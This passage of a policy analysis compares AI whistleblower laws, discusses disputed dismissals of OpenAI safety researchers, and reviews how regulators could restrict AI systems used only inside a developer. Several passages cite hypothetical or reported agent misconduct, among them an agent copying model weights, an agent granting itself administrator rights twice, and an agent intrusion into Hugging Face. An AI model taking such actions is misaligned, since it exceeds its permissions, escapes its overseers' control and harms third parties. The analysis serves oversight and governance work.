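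| **Anonymous channel** | Yes, inside large frontier developers | Confidential channels; each Member State decides whether to require anonymous ones | None required |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Not enacted |

### Who and what SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects the narrowest group of people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. For example, SB 53's own whistleblower provisions would not cover an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices an agent copying model weights, unless the engineer's job includes managing the risk of critical incidents.

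An older Californian statute fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior with power to act. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the server engineer could report a breach of the framework as a violation of law. A vague framework therefore also weakens whistleblower protection, since it contains fewer promises that a company can break.

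When there is no violation to report, SB 53 protects even a safety researcher only if the danger they report is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues contrast this threshold with the federal bill's, which is a "substantial and specific" danger. An AI agent that might shut down one hospital could easily meet the federal bill's threshold without meeting SB 53's.

SB 53's anonymous reporting channel is one of its better features. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report concerns internally without giving their names, update those who report every month on its response, and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. But the reports stay inside the company, so the channel is more useful to a board that wants to hear concerns than to a regulator trying to find out which systems exist.

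Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. This matters less than it seems, because the state's general whistleblower law can protect employees even if the conduct they report is not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception among the states in this respect.

### How far Article 87 goes in Europe

Article 87 of the AI Act applies Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and within its scope. This protection is valuable for internal systems because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. If an engineer in Dublin tells the AI Office about an unreleased model, and a court later decides that the model was never on the market, the engineer should still be protected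 as long as the belief was reasonable.

If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, the Directive also makes the employer prove that it had another, justified reason. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The Directive's main weakness for AI is that most frontier research takes place in the United States. A researcher dismissed by a company in San Francisco would have difficulty relying on European employment law.

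### The proposed federal protection

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues report that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Rep. Obernolte's office published the same month, also has a section against retaliation. None of these proposals had become law by late August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

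The federal bill would be a clear improvement for most staff. An employee would only have to show that their report contributed to the punishment. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and the company could not remove these rights by contract.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but find several gaps in it. The most important for internal systems comes from the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that an agent was dangerous and that the company's response was inadequate. A developer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new monitoring rule. The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, so it would not cover a report that a company had broken SB 53 unless the same facts fitted one of its other categories.

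The bill would also not protect independent evaluators whose contract is with an evaluation organisation rather than the developer. Someone at METR who discovered that a developer had hidden test results from a regulator might be unprotected even with excellent evidence. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement. The EU Directive is broader here because it covers people who learn of a breach through their work, even if the company responsible does not employ them.

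### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's review of it.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. Forlini reports that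 OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave it in person, not in writing. Balesni says that in the exit call OpenAI cited too much contact with outside safety organisations and hinted at leaked intellectual property. Balesni denies sharing any. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email.

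In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them. They say Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, told managers about this work and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. After opening a sensitive email by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a less monitorable model design.

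Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more sensitive information or harming the people involved, but it has not given the public enough detail to test its claim. METR declined to comment to NPR.

Even if the researchers' account is entirely accurate, the whistleblower laws would have given them little protection for what they describe:

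| Conduct | SB 53 | Directive 2019/1937, if the work had been in the EU | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to METR | Not protected, because METR is not a listed recipient | Not protected as a report, because METR is not an authority | Not protected, for the same reason |
| Warning superiors about a loss of monitorability | Protected if the danger was catastrophic | Protected if the warning concerned a breach of the AI Act | Protected if the danger was substantial and specific and the company had failed to respond appropriately |
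| Opening an executive's email by accident | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The three laws are written for whistleblowers who go to an authority or to someone inside the company. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions during an evaluation the company requested does neither. Bullock and Arnold point out that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They consider some limit necessary because a law that protected disclosures to anyone might let a disgruntled employee pass trade secrets to a competitor.

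The researchers' best legal argument would be that OpenAI dismissed them for internal warnings. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning, so they probably counted under SB 53 as employees responsible for managing serious risks. Wang, who worked on safety cases, may qualify too. If one of them had warned a superior of a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. In their public accounts, however, the researchers emphasise contacts with outsiders and do not identify a particular internal report as the cause.

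Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a protected disclosure. OpenAI dismissed Korbak about five weeks after METR published its analysis of the intrusion, within that period. But the presumption would not have applied to the conversations with METR, because the bill does not protect them.

The dispute matters for oversight whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. The researchers write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If the remaining staff think a frank answer to an auditor could get them fired, the company can keep its promise of outside access while the auditor learns very little. A narrow rule could reduce this problem without permitting leaks. It would protect good-faith communication with an evaluator the company appointed, on subjects within the evaluator's task and under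 the agreed security rules. It would also require the company to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who worked with that evaluator, so that a court could later check whether those reasons were true.

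## Enforcing when there is nothing to withdraw from sale

A regulator that finds a dangerous internal system must be able to make the developer restrict it or stop using it. Most of the strong powers in product law work by cutting off supply, but a developer can use its own model without supplying it to anyone. The regulator can instead fine the developer, order it to stop, or put pressure on the parts of its business that depend on outsiders. The AI laws now in force rely mainly on fines, and the fines in California and New York are too small to deter a large company.

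Suppose a regulator learns that a company's internal research agent has twice given itself administrator rights, and the company refuses to restrict it. The regulator could bar the agent from the market, but the company never meant to sell it. The regulator could also order a withdrawal or a recall, but the agent has never left the company, so there is no supply to stop and nothing to retrieve from users. None of these three powers would stop the company from using the agent internally.

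### What the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill would punish

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would impose duties on developers but not restrict their internal use of models. Anyone who builds a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join a new Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could "deploy" such a model without meeting these duties, but the bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that gave a new agent to all its engineers would not have deployed it, so the ban would not apply.

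Section 4(c) of the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking either the ban or the duty to take part, and that duty can apply as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run. A laboratory that released nothing and refused for a year to hand over its weights could owe $365 million or more. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they conclude that the bill has no way of enforcing its rules against a system that stays inside the company. They are right, though, that the department would first have to find out about the laboratory.

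The ban could even put indirect pressure on internal use, because it applies to any person who fails to meet the duty to take part. A company that hid its best internal model from the programme could not lawfully release any of its other large models until it cooperated.

The larger gap is that a bad test result would have no binding consequences. The programme would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain the model, but a company would meet its duty by taking part, however alarming the report was. The department could not order the company to stop using the model, or even to stop selling it.

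The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What a fine is worth to a large developer

An invented developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $55 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue:

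| Law or bill | Penalty | In the developer's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 26 minutes | In force |
| RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 26 or 79 minutes | From 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, models (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days ($600 million) | In force |
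| AI Act, systems built on the developer's own model (Article 75c) | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of defiance, on top of fines | 72 minutes a day ($2.7 million) | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | At least 26 minutes a day | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Up to $1 million per violation for each day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | 26 minutes or 4.4 hours a day | Not enacted |

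Whether $600 million is a lot depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the law requires a 14-day assessment before staff use a new model, and skipping it brings the company's next product to market 14 days earlier. If the product will add $4 billion a year in revenue, half of it profit, skipping the assessment is worth about $77 million.

A $1 million penalty would not deter this company even if the authorities always caught it, because it would still be $76 million ahead. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying was above roughly 13%. If the assessment took 60 days, the gain would be about $329 million, and the chance of paying would have to be above 55%. A stricter duty therefore needs better detection as well as a larger fine.

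These figures probably overstate the direct gain, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. They also leave out the value of staying ahead of a competitor, which could be much larger. Companies don't decide by such sums alone, though. Many obey a law because it is the law, and a company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules could lose staff and customers. A low maximum penalty may therefore be enough for a company that means to comply, but it does little to deter one that has decided staying ahead matters more.

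How a law counts violations can matter more than the maximum fine. SB 53 sets its limit per violation and does not provide that each day is a separate violation, so a company that ignores its own framework for six months might owe $1 million. Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with little revenue must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

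The percentage in Article 101 has a similar weakness. It applies to the previous year's turnover, so a company that has since tripled its revenue pays at most 3% of a much smaller figure. A developer that sells nothing has no turnover, so its maximum fine is €15 million even if investors have given it billions. A maximum based on spending on computing power would suit such a company better. The Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

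### Whether Article 93 can stop use or only supply

A fine does not stop the agent from running, so an authority that wants to stop it needs the power to give orders. For general-purpose models in the EU, that power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. The Commission may "request" three kinds of measure from a provider, and a provider that doesn't comply can face a fine under Article 101.

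- Point (a) covers steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on the representative that a foreign provider must appoint. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk.
- Point (b) covers "mitigation measures", without limiting them to supply. They could include cutting an agent off from the internet or suspending its use. But the Commission must first have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU.
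- Point (c) covers restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it and recalling it.

On its ordinary meaning, point (c) lets the Commission stop a developer from supplying a model but not from using it. The Commission could cite Recital 97 in response, which may be why the Act covers the internal model. If using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, then restricting its availability on the market should include restricting that use. A developer that had already lost the argument about the recital would struggle to deny this. The Commission's argument is weaker for a model that is also on sale, because the Act then applies without the recital. The developer could stop selling the model, tell the Commission that it had complied, and leave its engineers' access unchanged.

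The Commission can therefore probably stop internal use, but its safest route, point (b), is slow. It must first consult the board of national representatives, obtain access and complete an evaluation, and Article 93 does not provide for a temporary order in the meantime. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the developer is willing, this could be the quickest way to reduce an agent's permissions.

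The AI Office has more direct powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which include most research agents at frontier developers. It can order the company to comply by a certain date and impose daily penalties until it does. Under Article 79, an authority can forbid a company to put a non-compliant system into service, including for its own use, if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities require a firm to destroy a product or make it inoperable, a traditional sanction that does not depend on a sale. But these orders, the EU's strongest, enforce the rules on AI systems, which require very little of a research agent.

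### Orders that stop an activity

British workplace law focuses on the activity rather than the product. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a *prohibition notice* that halts it, immediately if necessary. The inspector doesn't have to show that anyone has broken the law. An appeal does not suspend the notice unless the tribunal orders it, and ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

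Inspectors will sometimes use such a fast power wrongly, so the right to appeal matters. In 2013, an inspector issued a notice prohibiting the use of corroded stairways on one of Chevron's North Sea installations. Chevron had the metal tested and found it strong enough. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that the tribunal could rely on those tests to cancel the notice, although the inspector could not have known about them. The same process would suit AI. An inspector could halt an agent immediately, and the developer could later bring its logs to a tribunal. The present law allows this only where the agent could seriously injure someone, so covering other kinds of harm would require a new law.

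The closest American proposal is in U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days, and can end sooner if the company asks for a hearing.
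2. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order could be narrow. It might let engineers keep using an agent to write code but forbid it to launch training runs, or allow those runs only with a particular safeguard. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by renaming the agent or using it to train a replacement. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. In the invented example, defying an order for 14 days could cost $140 million, nearly twice the gain.

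The power has a high threshold. Catastrophic risk means roughly what it means in SB 53, so an agent that steals code from another company would probably not qualify. The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override most state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and replace them with federal versions that cover internal use. If the Secretary were reluctant to act, nobody else could easily step in.

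Rep. Jay Obernolte and several colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The same week, Baeza Garcia reported on a separate bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September, the act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared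 Committee this Summer*, 2026). Like the Senate bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

Under a licensing system, the company may not operate without permission, and the authority can suspend that permission if the company breaks the licence conditions. Britain licenses nuclear sites, and the EU requires consent for dangerous work with genetically modified micro-organisms. For AI, the licence could cover a data centre, or the use of more than a certain number of chips for internal research. A large data centre is hard to hide, and the authority would not need to know which model was running.

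A data centre that runs a company's internal research agents usually serves customers too. Closing it would also cut off hospitals and schools, so the company might doubt that the authority would ever do it. A licence for internal research capacity avoids this problem, provided the authority can check how the company divides its chips between research and customers. The licence would also have to cover rented chips, perhaps by making cloud providers responsible for checking that their tenants are licensed.

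### Indirect leverage

Most frontier developers also sell something, raise money or work for governments, and each of these gives outsiders a hold over them.

The strongest enforcement tool is a condition on released products. Kwon and Casper suggest barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. The hypothetical developer could lose up to $55 million for each day its products were off the market, far more than the largest daily fine in the table. Withdrawing existing products would also hurt customers, so a ban on new releases is a more realistic threat. Such conditions have no effect on a laboratory that sells nothing. They also work only if the regulator learns of the internal breach, and a company that stands to lose sales has more reason to hide one.

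**Liability to injured third parties** does not depend on a regulator. If an agent broke into a company's systems, the company could sue the developer for negligence, and its claim would be stronger if the developer had ignored earlier warnings. But US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software that reaches the market or enters service after 9 December 2026, and entering service can include first use without an earlier sale. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work. A company whose code was stolen therefore could not use it, though a patient harmed by an escaped agent might be able to.

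The victim of an attack must also find out whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI on 16 July, because it did not yet know where the attack had come from. Once a lawsuit is under way, though, an American court can make the developer produce internal records that a regulator might never have thought to request.

Developers can also be liable for **false statements**. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their published frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is again at most $1 million, but investors who relied on a false statement could claim much more under securities law. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only the reports that accompany a release, so it would not apply to a false summary of internal use, although lying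 to the federal government is already a crime. Kwon and Casper add the option of making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Enforcing any of these rules requires someone to compare the statement with what happens inside the company, and usually only an auditor or an employee can do that.

**Government contracts** may be the most underrated of these levers. An agency that buys a developer's models could require it to list its internal agents, keep their logs and admit inspectors, without a new statute. In the United States, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from a company that obtains payment by falsely certifying that it meets such terms. An employee can start the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered if it succeeds. None of the other levers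 offers such a reward to the people most likely to know of a violation. But the Act applies only if the term mattered to the government's decision to pay, and an agency that depends on a model may prefer not to ask for such terms.

### When the model, staff and servers are elsewhere

Unlike a robotic cell, which has to stand where the castings are, a research agent can run in Oregon for an engineer in Munich, and the company can move it to another data centre within days.

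If a Californian developer sells models in the EU but does all its internal work in the United States, the Commission can still use its powers over the models on sale to fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover and restrict those sales. It cannot send anyone to the laboratory in California, and its rules may not apply to a purely internal model there. Collecting a fine is manageable if the company has a European subsidiary or European customers who owe it money. If it has neither, the Commission could hardly enforce its decision, because American courts generally do not collect foreign governments' fines.

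American states are better placed, since most leading developers are headquartered in California. SB 53 has no geographical limit, so a company would not escape it just by moving its servers to Nevada. A developer might argue that California cannot regulate research in another state, though the Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it refused to strike down a Californian law merely because it affected farms elsewhere. But that law governed pork sold in California, and nobody sells an internal model there. New York's law is easier to avoid, because it covers only models with some link to the state.

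Whether developers would move their internal work depends on what they would have to move. Changing access rights is easy. To stay outside the EU's rules on own use, a company may only have to keep the agent away from its European offices, though this would slow work in Dublin. Moving computation is harder, because large data centres are scarce and take years to build. Moving several hundred researchers and their families is harder still, and some would join a competitor instead. Rules are therefore easiest to avoid when they depend on where somebody uses a model, and hardest when they apply to the company wherever it operates. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be hard to avoid because they would bind affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer break them. Handing the model to a subsidiary in Singapore would not help as long as the parent company stayed within reach of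 American courts.

The EU could reach foreign laboratories by making safe internal use a condition of selling frontier models in Europe, wherever that use takes place. The US government would probably object to European rules for research in California, and the EU would need a way to check compliance from a distance, such as reports from auditors it trusted. A developer could also leave the European market. If the invented company made a quarter of its sales there, it would lose $5 billion a year in revenue by leaving, about 65 times what it gained by skipping one 14-day assessment.
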